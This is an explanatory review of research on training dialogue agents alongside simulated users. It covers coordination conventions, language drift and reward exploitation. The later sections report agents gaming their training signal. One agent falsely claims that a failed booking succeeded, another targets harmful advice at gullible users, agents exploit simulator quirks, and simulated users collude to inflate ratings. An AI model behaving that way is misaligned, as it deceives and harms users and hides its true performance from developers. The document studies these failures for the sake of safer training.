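| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
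| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 1 uses no conventions and still averages over 20 points. By level 4, the cross-play gap shrinks to 0.36 points, compared with 6.62 for Other-Play. The gain with the cloned bot is much smaller, about two points at best, though the advantage was larger in the two-player game, 16.76 to 8.55. Levels above the second bring no improvement with the cloned bot, so agents that agree with each other have not necessarily learned what people do.

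The recipe is hard to apply to conversation because no rule makes a customer's sentences true, whereas Hanabi's rules make every hint true, even if a random player gives it. If the customer picks her sentences at random, "I must land by 3" gives no information about her plans, so an agent built on a random π₀ would ignore her, just as Bob ignores the light. The starting policy would already have to use ordinary language with its ordinary meanings, and the result could only be as good as that policy.

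### Strategies written for strangers

Both methods change how a neural network learns. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues instead asked language models to write the strategy as a computer program (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*). Each coding agent received the rules of a game and had two hours to write and revise a program. It could test the program only by self-play. The researchers told the agents that their programs' partners in the actual games would come from separate runs, and warned them against private conventions. The finished program ran without the language model during the games.

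One of their kitchens, from a harder version of Overcooked, involves the same choice as the ambiguous "by 3". Only one cook can see which soup the customer ordered. That cook can press a button that shows the order to both, for a 5-point penalty, or the pair can develop its own signals with no penalty. Self-play agents averaged 154 points with their training partners but −55 with others, since each wrong dish loses 20 points. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored lower in self-play, averaging 138, but did almost as well with strangers, averaging 137.

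The models' instructions mattered as well as their ability. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximize only the self-play score, the more capable models scored higher but also had a larger cross-play gap. More capable models may therefore still form private conventions if developers keep rewarding success with one partner, as joint training usually does.

The researchers used Hanabi to test what a written convention adds. Many human players follow the H-group conventions, a public guide to what hints should mean. Some coding agents received the guide's beginner level, and others received only the game's rules. The table shows average scores in two-player games. "Human-data bots" learned from records of human games, and the "H-group bot" is a program that follows the guide.

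| Strategy | Guide supplied | Other runs | Human-data bots | H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | no | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | yes | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Astra's program | yes | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

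With the guide, both models came close to the 21.05 points that the H-group bot scores with itself. But they could already recall most of the guide when questioned. This may help explain why, even without being given a copy, they wrote programs that did better with the H-group bot than Off-Belief Learning did. Prior knowledge probably doesn't fully explain their results elsewhere. Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked kitchens in the benchmark, yet its programs beat every earlier method there at working with partners from other runs.

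The last row combines the two approaches. The researchers trained a neural network by self-play and added a term to its objective that favoured the moves Astra's program would have made. The network played nearly as well as one trained by ordinary self-play, but the written guide influenced which conventions it learned. Developers could use the same method to train an agent with a simulated user if someone can write down how the two should understand each other.

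### Users who have not read the guide

A shared guide helps when both sides follow it. Supplying the guide made little consistent difference with the human-data bots, which had learned from ordinary games. Astra's average rose by 0.85 points and Claude Fable's fell by 1.17, and neither change is clearly larger than the statistical noise. These bots are the closer match to an airline customer, who has never seen a list of how the agent interprets her phrases. They are still programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings.

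People and models that have read a guide may also fail to apply it correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, wrote programs that averaged 13.82 points when paired with themselves if it had only the rules, and 1.54 if it also had the guide. Even the stronger models did worse on the guide's worked examples than on questions about its content. If an airline published its agent's conventions, customers would have to study them and then apply them correctly while changing a flight.

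A more basic obstacle in joint training is that nobody writes the conventions down. They develop inside two neural networks, so a developer has to discover a convention before publishing or correcting it. Training with a varied population of partners may prevent some conventions from forming.

An agent can avoid much of the problem by stating its assumption when it matters: "I'll look for flights that land by 3 p.m. Is that right?" The customer can answer without knowing the agent's conventions, but the agent will learn to ask only if the reward makes the extra turn worthwhile.

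## How does language change when only task success is rewarded?

If the reward checks only whether the right flight ends up in the booking system, the simulated customer and the agent can use any words they like, as long as the agent decodes them correctly. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, describe the simplest case. One side sees something, o, and sends a message, m. The other side reads the message and takes an action, a. In the airline example, o is the customer's goal and a is the booking. The pair's average reward is

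J = Σ p(o) · U(m | o) · A(a | m) · R(o, a)

The sum runs over all goals, messages and actions. U is the probability that the user sends m when the goal is o, and A is the probability that the agent responds to m with a. The reward R does not depend on m. Suppose the simulated user starts writing "Thursday" for Friday and "Friday" for Thursday, and the agent swaps the two days back. The sum then has the same terms in a different order, so J doesn't change. With ten messages, there are more than 3.6 million such relabellings, and all of them earn the same reward.

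Ordinary English is just one of these codes. A pair that starts with English gains nothing by leaving it, but if random exploration or a small penalty on length moves the pair away, the reward doesn't bring it back. A frozen partner limits this drift somewhat, because it misreads new wording and the reward drops, but a partner that is also learning can adapt to the new wording.

### Codes invented from nothing

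In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two small neural networks meaningless symbols and rewarded them only for success at a task. Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. One network, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, had to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape, and could ask two questions of one symbol each. In every version of the game, the pair learned to answer perfectly for the training objects, but success on the roughly 13 objects kept out of training varied widely.

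| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pair of symbols, so it had no pair for a new object. With twelve answer symbols, which was exactly enough, the agents still did not give each colour, shape and style its own symbol. The meaning of the second symbol depended on the first, and the same symbol meant different things in different tasks.

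Only the last version produced a compositional code, whose symbols have stable meanings that can be combined. When the question was about colour, for instance, the answer "1" always meant blue. The answerer could not remember the previous turn, so it could not give a symbol one meaning in the first turn and another in the second. Kottur and colleagues reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory at the same time, so the experiment does not show which change mattered more.

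A language model playing an airline customer has a vocabulary of many thousands of words and can see the whole conversation. Kottur's networks, with similarly few limits on vocabulary and memory, could succeed without a compositional code. The language model starts with such a code because it was trained on English, but rewarding only task success does little to preserve it.

### The bots that Facebook supposedly shut down

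An early case of drift away from English appeared in work on Deal or No Deal, the negotiation game that Liao and colleagues later used with GPT-3.5. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between people, trained small networks to imitate them, and then improved the networks by reinforcement learning. When they updated both negotiators, the dialogue moved away from human language, so they froze one and trained only the other. They also added a round of imitation learning after every four reinforcement updates. They mention the divergence only briefly and do not measure it.

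At the end of July 2017, the press reported this as Facebook shutting down chatbots that had invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of the coverage, including a Sun headline about whether machines were taking over. The invented language consisted of lines such as "to me to me to me to me". The fact-checking site Snopes quotes the explanation given by Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers: "There was no reward to sticking to English language." A Facebook spokesperson quoted in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* said the researchers stopped the chatbots from using it because it wasn't what they had set out to investigate and was affecting their study. Their paper had already described the fix, a change to a training setting, in June.

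Freezing one side kept the language usable, but it did not make the negotiator better with people. Against the frozen model, the trained negotiator's average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. With people, its score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues noticed that their reward-driven models often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. The frozen model tended to give in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

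### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three problems that are all called "language drift". They are easiest to see with the airline customer who wants to fly on Thursday, land by 3 p.m. and pay at most $100 extra.

In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical, which anyone who reads the transcript will notice. For example, the simulated customer writes "Thursday Thursday land three three hundred", and the agent books the right flight.

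In semantic drift, sentences stay grammatical but words change their meaning. For example, the customer writes "I'd like a window seat on Thursday", using "window seat" to mean landing by 3 p.m. The sentence looks normal on its own, but a developer can catch the problem by comparing it with the customer's written instruction, which contains nothing about seats.

In pragmatic drift, the message is fluent and true, but the trained partner infers something from it that a person would not. For example, the customer might write "Thursday works for me" when she has a deadline and a spending limit, and "Thursday would be fine" when she has neither. The agent has learned the difference and books accordingly, while a human agent would take the two sentences to mean the same thing.

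This third kind is the hardest to see because every message is good English and agrees with the customer's instruction. The problem shows only in how the listener acts on the message, so detecting it requires testing the messages on a different listener. As a rough measure, Lazaridou and colleagues use the difference between the trained listener's success and a human listener's, which is a cross-play gap with a person as the new partner.

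### From French to German through English

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied the first two kinds in a translation game. One model translates French into English, and a second translates that English into German. The researchers first trained each model separately on transcribed talks, then trained the two together on about 30,000 photo captions that exist in all three languages. The second model learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first received more reward when its English led the second to assign a higher probability to the correct German. The reward did not score the English itself, but the researchers could measure its drift by comparing it with correct English captions.

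They measured both translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. They also limited each English message to the length of the French sentence, because the first model otherwise kept repeating words.

| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only, first frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
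| Both, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, plus language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When only the German was rewarded, the first model's English score fell by more than half. One reference caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The word "man" was missing, yet the second model produced fluent German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table. Semantic drift also occurred. In one training run, the first model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the two models must have developed this meaning during joint training.

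German improved by 8.2 points when both models were trained, but it still improved by 6.1 when the first model was frozen and only the second adapted to the captions. Letting the English change therefore added only about two points.

Lee and colleagues then added two terms to the first model's reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(image | English)

The second term comes from a separate language model and is higher when the message looks like ordinary English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to photographs and is higher when the message fits the photo. β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts.

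The language-model reward mainly repaired grammar. The first model reproduced 57% of the words such as "a" and "the" in the reference sentences, and adding the reward raised this to 72%. The figure for nouns rose only from 38% to 39%, and the figure for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The sentence about the old man became readable but no longer mentioned the colour of the jacket. The model also began adding quotation marks to its captions, probably because they are common in the language model's training text.

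Adding the image reward to the language-model reward restored meaning. The figure rose to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives, the jacket was again described as black, and the researchers found no more swaps like "punk". On its own, the image reward did little to improve the English, as the fourth row shows. The best combination used a language model trained on photo captions and brought the English score to 26.24, close to its starting value.

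The pairs with extra rewards also produced better German than the pair that was free to drift, so drift was not necessary for success here. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards narrowed the range of messages the first model had to search.

A customer's deadline can't be photographed, so an airline would need something else to tie words to their meanings. The obvious choice is the simulated customer's written instruction, because a model could check each message against it. This check would catch the false "window seat" but would accept both versions of the Thursday sentence.

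### Fluent, true and misunderstood

Lazaridou and colleagues looked for pragmatic drift using cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. A speaker model saw two similar pictures and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right one, which it could do half the time by guessing. The listener learned alongside the speaker, and people later took its place.

| How the speaker learned | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
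|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for changing its wording | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among 20 candidate sentences | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that invented its own code did best with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant. Rewarding a speaker that already knew English helped it a little with its partner and made it much worse with people. The last speaker did better because the researchers froze the part that writes sentences, so the reward could influence which sentence it chose but not how it wrote one.

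Drift can also occur when the speaker only chooses among existing messages. In a further experiment, it picked from captions that people had written for the picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the choosing part learned, the trained listener identified the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When the speaker's and listener's vision networks also learned, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person had to guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest the speaker and listener might have taken the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or even a darker picture.

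The four-point drop with people is small, and chance could explain much of it. The change in the gap between the two listeners, from −4 to +8 points, is more convincing. The speaker had only about five captions to choose from per picture. A simulated customer that writes its own sentences can say the same thing in many more ways, which leaves more room for hidden distinctions.

### More tasks, steadier meanings

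The remedies so far limit the messages. Jacob and colleagues instead changed the tasks, reasoning that a word is harder to redefine if it has to work in several tasks.

They proved this for a tiny game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. In the first task, the triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let u be the probability that the instructor says "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and let e be the probability that the executor does what the words mean. Training changes them at these rates:

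change in u = e − ½

change in e = u − ½

Suppose the executor starts fairly reliable, with e = 0.7, but the instructor usually says the wrong thing, with u = 0.2. Then u rises at a rate of 0.2 while e falls at a rate of 0.3. Because the executor changes faster, the pair ends up using "push red" to mean blue. Jacob and colleagues show that this happens whenever u + e starts below 1.

Now add a second task in which the triangle calls for blue, with its own instructor but the same executor. The two instructors start with the same habits, and their probabilities of saying "push red" for a triangle are u₁ and u₂. The executor's rate of change becomes

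(u₁ − ½) − (u₂ − ½) = u₁ − u₂

The difference u₁ − u₂ is zero at first, so the executor does not change. Because the executor mostly follows the plain meaning, the first instructor learns to say "push red" for a triangle and the second learns to say "push blue". The difference then becomes positive, which pushes e towards 1. The words keep their meaning wherever the instructors start, as long as e starts above one half. The proof covers only two messages and very simple policies.

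The researchers also tested the idea in a strategy game where an instructor picks one of 500 fixed English sentences and an executor commands an army. The sentences could not become ungrammatical, so only their meanings could drift. After joint training on the standard rules, the executor sometimes made spearmen when told to make swordsmen, which was an advantage because spearmen were slightly stronger in this game. Joint training on three versions of the rules, with a separate instructor for each, made such confusions about a third less common.

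Jacob and colleagues paired the executors with an instructor trained only to imitate people. The executor trained on three versions of the game won 60.7% of games, and the one trained only on the standard rules won 48.4%. But the first had also played three times as many games, and an executor that played that many under the standard rules alone won 59.2%. In three further tests, training on three versions gave an advantage of two to four points when total experience was equal. Varied tasks seem to help beyond the extra practice, but only modestly in this game.

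An airline could apply the idea by training one agent on refunds, seat changes and rebookings together. This would make it harder for the agent to treat "window seat" as a deadline, since some customers would actually want a window seat. The airline could also use other remedies, such as seeded iterated learning, in which a student model periodically learns from a reward-trained teacher.

### Large pretrained models

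All the networks in these experiments were small by current standards. Large language models start with much better English, which means that their English can deteriorate further and that they can adopt a new code quickly.

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, showed GPT-4o and three other models ten pictures and told them to invent a concise language for describing them. With descriptions of about ten characters, pairs of GPT-4o models identified 89% of flags in their invented language and 79% in ordinary English. The model receiving each description had the sender's dictionary, with entries such as "Lionblade" for a lion holding a sword. Fifteen people without the dictionary picked the right flag 43% of the time from the invented descriptions and 85% of the time from ordinary English. The invented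 descriptions they saw had one word and the English ones five, so part of that difference comes from length.

In another condition, the models had to invent a language that outsiders would not understand. Two copies of GPT-4o that each wrote their own dictionary, without seeing the other's, still succeeded on 71% of flags. Success was 43% when the receiver was Qwen2-VL, a model from another company. With a shared dictionary, the two receivers did almost equally well, at 98% and 94%, so the larger gap with separate dictionaries probably reflects what the two copies of GPT-4o had in common. Developers often build the agent and the simulated user from the same model, so the two may interpret each other's odd phrasing correctly before joint training begins.

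Carmeli's results show what large models can do when asked, but provide little evidence of how often training would produce such changes. The models were explicitly prompted to change their language, their parameters stayed the same, and the dictionary was available to read. A trained change develops because it earns reward, stays in the parameters after the prompt is gone, and comes without a dictionary.

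Training can also produce shorthand that people understand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to describe the same four pictures repeatedly to a simulated listener, which was not itself trained. At each turn the model produced four descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. With human listeners and photographs, the model's messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. A model trained for success alone wrote messages that became 7% longer over a game. When the model was trained only for brevity, a simulated test listener did little better than guessing.

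The listener in training was fixed, which must have helped keep the messages readable. Timing also mattered, because the model shortened its descriptions within each game and people saw the correct picture after every guess, so they could learn the shorthand as it formed. In joint training, by contrast, an agent and its simulated user form their shorthand over thousands of conversations before any real customer talks to the agent.

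The newest evidence on drift through training concerns the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics. They compared training models to imitate written solutions with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. To measure readability, they gave other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the original model's answer.

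For two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow when learned from reward than when learned by imitation. Copies of the same model from other reward-trained runs also found it hard to follow, so each run had drifted differently. The third model, Qwen, could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. Its reasoning stayed about as readable as under imitation. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. If this also holds for conversation, an agent that can already handle most bookings should drift less than one learning an unfamiliar service.

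Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This does not contradict the translation game, where limits on drift improved the German, because the theorem concerns the best possible model, while Lee and colleagues measured the models that training actually produced. The theorem's definition of drift also includes the final answer, so a model that becomes more certain of the right answer than people are counts as drifting even if its reasoning reads exactly as before. The theorem therefore does not show that plain wording lowers reward. Sullivan and Koller defend their definition of drift but have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

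Reasoning text also has no second reader during training, whereas a simulated user has to understand the agent's messages for the task to succeed. Unclear wording is penalized if that user is frozen and reads like a person, but a user that is also being trained can learn to understand the wording, as the German translator did with "punk".

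## How can the reward rise while real users gain nothing?

An agent and its simulated user can raise their reward without helping real users, even if they keep to plain English. In one-sided exploitation, the simulator is frozen and the agent learns to exploit its quirks, such as a phrasing that reliably gets it to give a hint. In mutual exploitation, which is a form of collusion, the simulated user also learns, and it changes in ways that raise both scores. Freezing the simulator prevents mutual exploitation but not one-sided exploitation, while joint training allows both.

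### Learning one user's quirks

*LOGIGEN* provides a controlled test of one-sided exploitation, which it calls "user-simulator hacking", by comparing a predictable simulator with a more random one. Both simulators were the same frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and differed only in temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The researchers trained one 32-billion-parameter agent with the simulator at temperature 0.1 and another with it at 1.0.

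Rewards rose faster at 0.1. The researchers also tested both agents at intervals on τ²-bench, with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On the retail tasks, the score of the agent trained at 0.1 peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The score did not drop when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the same test. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent.

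In LOGIGEN, the reward comes from comparing the database with the correct one, so the agent could not raise it by flattering a judge. The agent did complete more tasks, but only with a simulated user whose replies it had learned to steer or anticipate. An agent that had grown used to one model's phrasing could produce the same curves as one that had learned to draw out hints. In both cases, a developer watching the training reward would have continued training well past the point where the agent performed best.

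In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in the negotiation game Deal or No Deal. They trained a 9-billion-parameter negotiator against a frozen model of the same size. The negotiator reached a deal in 89.7% of games with that partner, 79.4% with GLM-5.2 and 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The value it won per completed deal also fell, from 0.76 with its training partner to 0.32 with DeepSeek. It had apparently learned to take advantage of a training partner that gave in easily.

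The researchers also trained two negotiators together, rewarding each only for its own points. They reached a deal in 97.4% of games with each other and in 93–98% of games with the two outside models, so joint training doesn't always produce mutual exploitation. Neither negotiator could gain just by being more generous, because concessions lowered its own score. The negotiators also sometimes practised with older versions of each other, which may explain part of the improvement.

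### What a trained user can change

When the agent and the simulated user share a reward, the simulated user gets more reward by making the agent's job easier. The table lists changes that could raise the reward in the airline example, depending on how the developer measures success.

| Change in the simulated customer | When it raises the reward |
|---|---|
| She recites her deadline and spending limit in her first message | Whenever success counts, and more so if each turn has a cost |
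| She asks for an easier booking, for instance by dropping the spending limit | When the grader compares the booking with her request instead of her written instruction |
| She accepts a flight that lands at 5 p.m. | When the grader treats her acceptance as success |
| She ends the conversation early | When turns have a cost, or when a longer conversation would expose the agent's mistakes |
| She gives every reply the top rating | When her ratings are part of the reward |

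If the reward depends only on whether the final database is correct, the simulated customer can't increase it by accepting a bad flight or inflating her ratings. She can still increase it by revealing everything at once, because she then does get the right flight.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu et al., 2026) tested several of these behaviours by instructing simulated users to adopt them. The simulated users replayed real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as web apps and games. Telling the users to favour one agent changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of four existing sets of simulator-quality measures detected the favouritism. Another test compared groups of ordinary simulated users with groups told to approve broken work. The best available measure from VISTA, one of the four sets, gave the approving group the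 higher score about 99% of the time.

A developer who rewards a simulator for realism could therefore encourage the behaviour the reward is meant to prevent. The researchers' own measures had a similar weakness. Their ordinary simulator talked for longer than real people did, so cutting its conversations short raised some of its realism scores. These simulated users were following instructions, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often training would produce such habits.

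### The customer who says everything at once

Early disclosure is the hardest of these changes to prevent with a better success check. A small calculation shows how much harm it can do. Suppose the right booking depends on three facts about the customer, each with two possible values, such as whether she has to land by 3 p.m. Only one of the eight possible bookings is then right. The agent and the simulated customer share a reward of 1 for success, minus 0.05 for each turn.

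At first the agent asks three questions and succeeds 90% of the time:

0.90 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.75

The simulated customer then learns to state all three facts in her first message. The agent always succeeds, in one turn:

1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95

The agent no longer needs its questions and stops asking them. Now suppose that only 20% of real customers volunteer all three facts, and that the agent guesses among the eight bookings for everyone else. Its success rate and score with real customers are:

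0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × ⅛ = 0.30

0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

During training, the reward rose from 0.75 to 0.95. Assuming the questions would have worked equally well with real customers, the agent's score with them fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

A better agent would ask only when a fact was missing. With real customers it would average 0.79, because it would score 0.95 with one customer in five and 0.75 with the rest. With the trained simulator it would score 0.95, the same as the agent that never asks. The training reward therefore doesn't favor the better agent, and the habit of asking can disappear through updates made for other reasons.

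Removing the penalty per turn doesn't solve this, because success still rises from 90% to 100% when the simulated customer tells the agent everything. Cai and colleagues argue more generally that once a simulated user reveals what the agent was supposed to find out, no later change to the reward can restore the intended conversation. A bonus for questions, for example, might teach the agent to ask for facts it already has. The developer therefore has to control what the customer reveals and when.

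*Not Every User Says It All* measured how an agent performs with less information by randomly replacing about 40% of a simulated customer's sentences with "[inaudible]". On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with a fully audible customer fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. The same model's success rate before training fell from 46.7% to 32.0%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the missing information itself, and the trained agent still did better than the untrained one. This is a milder case than the calculation, because the training customer was frozen, so it never learned to volunteer more.

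The study also suggests that asking more questions does not always help. On a second set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often when a reply was missing a sentence, but their success rate changed by less than two percentage points. The agents often failed to recognise which facts were missing, and telling them did not make them act on it. An agent that has lost the habit of asking may therefore need to relearn what to ask and how to use the answer.

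### Winning approval from a few users

If the reward is the user's approval, the agent can raise it without completing the task. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. In each round, the model talked with simulated users whose weights stayed fixed, and who in effect gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model on the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones.

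In one task, the agent tried to make a booking, but the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the agent admitted the problem. The agent learned to claim it had made the booking, to talk the user out of the plan, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

Another task involved conversations about personal problems, such as drug use or violence. Only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful encouragement, and notes from earlier conversations gave the agent clues about which users these were. It learned to give them that encouragement while still giving the others sensible advice. For example, in two nearly identical conversations, a chef asked for help after losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The agent offered to help him find the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but told him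 that his wife should be more submissive when they described him as gullible.

Such a narrow habit is easy to miss. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

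The researchers instructed the simulated users to approve of this behaviour, and no real people took part. So the experiments show that an agent can find and target a weakness in its ratings, but not how common such weaknesses are among real users. The share of susceptible users stayed at 2% because the simulator was frozen. If the simulator learned from the same ratings, it would earn more reward by simulating easily pleased users, and they could become more common.

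Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a car-sales agent together with a simulated customer. The agent was rewarded mainly for persuading the customer to accept a follow-up contact, and the customer for behaving realistically. When tested on simulated customers not used in training, the 9-billion-parameter agent had a success rate of 89.6%, compared with 62.8% after learning only from recorded calls. Its rate of hallucinations, or made-up claims, also rose from 2.5% to 8.5%. Agents trained against frozen customers had hallucination rates of 8.5% to 13.5%, so the sales reward is a more likely cause than joint training. A test with unfamiliar partners showed that the agent had become more persuasive in general, which doesn't mean that it served customers better.

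### When the tasks come from training too

A trained user also influences which conversations the agent learns from next, so mistakes on one side can feed back through the other. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of feedback with programming puzzles. A single 4-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs as the proposer and predicted what they would print as the solver. Reinforcement learning updated the model in both roles, and the proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed.

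The researchers varied two safeguards. One was a data gate, which ran each program twice and admitted it to the training pool only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. The other was a solver reward based on the program's real output. As an alternative to this reward, they tried a self-consistency reward that uses no correct answers. The solver answers each question 16 times, and each answer aᵢ earns the share of answers that match it:

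R(aᵢ) = (number of answers equal to aᵢ) / 16

If 12 of the answers are "7", each of those 12 earns 0.75, whatever the program actually prints.

The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. The second set of tasks used a tiny programming language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. The ranges cover different versions of the proposer's reward.

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Tiny language |
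|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Self-consistency | on | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct output | off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Self-consistency | off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the gate, the self-consistency reward on Python climbed close to its maximum of 1 within about 200 steps, while accuracy fell close to zero. The solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Since all 16 answers then earned the same reward, it had no signal to correct itself. The reward for correct output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so the solver could no longer learn from the "correct" answer.

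Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the gate and that no reward is enough without it. Their Python results support this, but in the tiny language, the reward for correct output kept accuracy near its starting level even with the gate off. A sound reward can therefore prevent collapse if every task has a clear answer, though the solver didn't clearly improve in that test.

A better-informed proposer made the collapse faster. The informed proposer's reward estimated a program's difficulty by comparing the solver's answers with the real output, while the uninformed proposer's reward compared them with whatever output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues attribute the faster collapse to the informed proposer's cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a single answer, right or wrong. The proposer's knowledge didn't correct the solver, because the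 solver's own reward didn't depend on the real output. Both versions ended near zero on Python, but in the tiny language the informed proposer's solver ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

In runs that rewarded the solver for self-consistency, the researchers also let some faulty programs through the gate. When they admitted 5% of these programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs barely changed. When they admitted 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.004. In another run, they kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Test accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the run with a strict gate throughout. Oddly, admitting faulty programs late did more damage than admitting them from the start, which suggests that individual runs vary considerably.

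The comparison with simulated users only partly holds. Like the proposer, a trained customer helps determine what the agent practises on, and a check outside the pair can keep bad material out of training. An airline could discard conversations in which the customer contradicts her written instruction. But a colluding customer is rewarded when the agent succeeds, whereas the proposer was rewarded when the solver failed. The proposer and solver were also the same model, so learning in one role could directly affect the other.

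The largest difference is that a computer can run a program to find its output, while no such check exists for whether a simulated customer behaves like a real person. A customer who recites her entire instruction never contradicts it, so the airline's gate would let her through. To catch her, the airline would also have to check when she reveals each fact, which requires knowing when real customers usually do.

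### Simulated users that rate the agent

In October 2026, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* made a practical case for using the simulator as the grader. Its simulated user writes a private evaluation of each reply, including a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the simulator on real ChatGPT conversations. The people in them had not written such evaluations, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them.

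The simulators' ratings are useful but rough. On 909 conversations that people had also rated, ratings from simulators of three sizes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. Models that were only prompted to act as users reached 0.24 to 0.34.

The researchers then froze the simulator and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on its ratings. A separate model checked the agent's answers to new tasks against fixed lists of requirements. The agent met 41.4% of the requirements, up from 28.8% before training. An agent trained with the same simulator but an external judge met 41.1%, and its training took more than twice as much computation. A frozen simulator can therefore provide a workable reward even when its ratings are imperfect.

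The situation changes if the simulator is also trained to raise those ratings. Let r_φ(d) be the average rating that a simulator with parameters φ gives to conversation d. The shared objective is then

J(θ, φ) = E[ r_φ(d) ]

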